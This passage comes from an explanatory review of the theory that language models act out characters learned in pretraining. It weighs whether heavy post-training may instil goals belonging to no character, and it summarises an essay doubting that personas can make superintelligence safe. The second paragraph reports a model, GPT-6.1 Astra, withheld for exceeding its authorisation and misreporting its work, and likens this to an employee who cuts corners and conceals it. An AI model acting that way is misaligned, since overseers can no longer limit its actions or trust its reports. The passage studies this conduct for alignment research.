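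Marks and colleagues are less confident that the theory will remain useful. Developers greatly increased the scale of post-training in 2025, and more post-training gives models more opportunity to learn goals that don't belong to any character. Tasks unlike anything people do, such as running equipment in hundreds of factories at once, might also fit no character in the pretraining text. Marks and colleagues write that the theory didn't seem to become less useful during 2025, but they didn't measure this.

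The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle the question. Amram and *Story Imprinting* used prompts and supervised fine-tuning, not long runs of reinforcement learning. A new drive might appear in a system like GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back for exceeding its authorisation and misreporting its work. But those faults would also fit a familiar human character, the ambitious employee who cuts corners and conceals it. A developer could try to distinguish the two explanations by saving versions of one model throughout a long run and checking whether features for human traits become worse at predicting its misbehaviour. Gradual change would still be hard to classify, because training might distort the Assistant, without replacing it, until it no longer resembled anyone in the pretraining text.

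*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* objects to relying on characters to make artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system far more capable than people, safe, even if the theory describes current models correctly. The essay argues that a human-like character would not develop into a superintelligence the way a human would, so its values would differ from those humans would reach, and that even a small difference could be fatal. It offers no way to avoid this except making models learn and grow exactly as people do, and says that probably no one knows how to do that. The experiments on current models can't test this argument, because they measure how closely the Assistant resembles a person now, not whether the resemblance would last through much more training.
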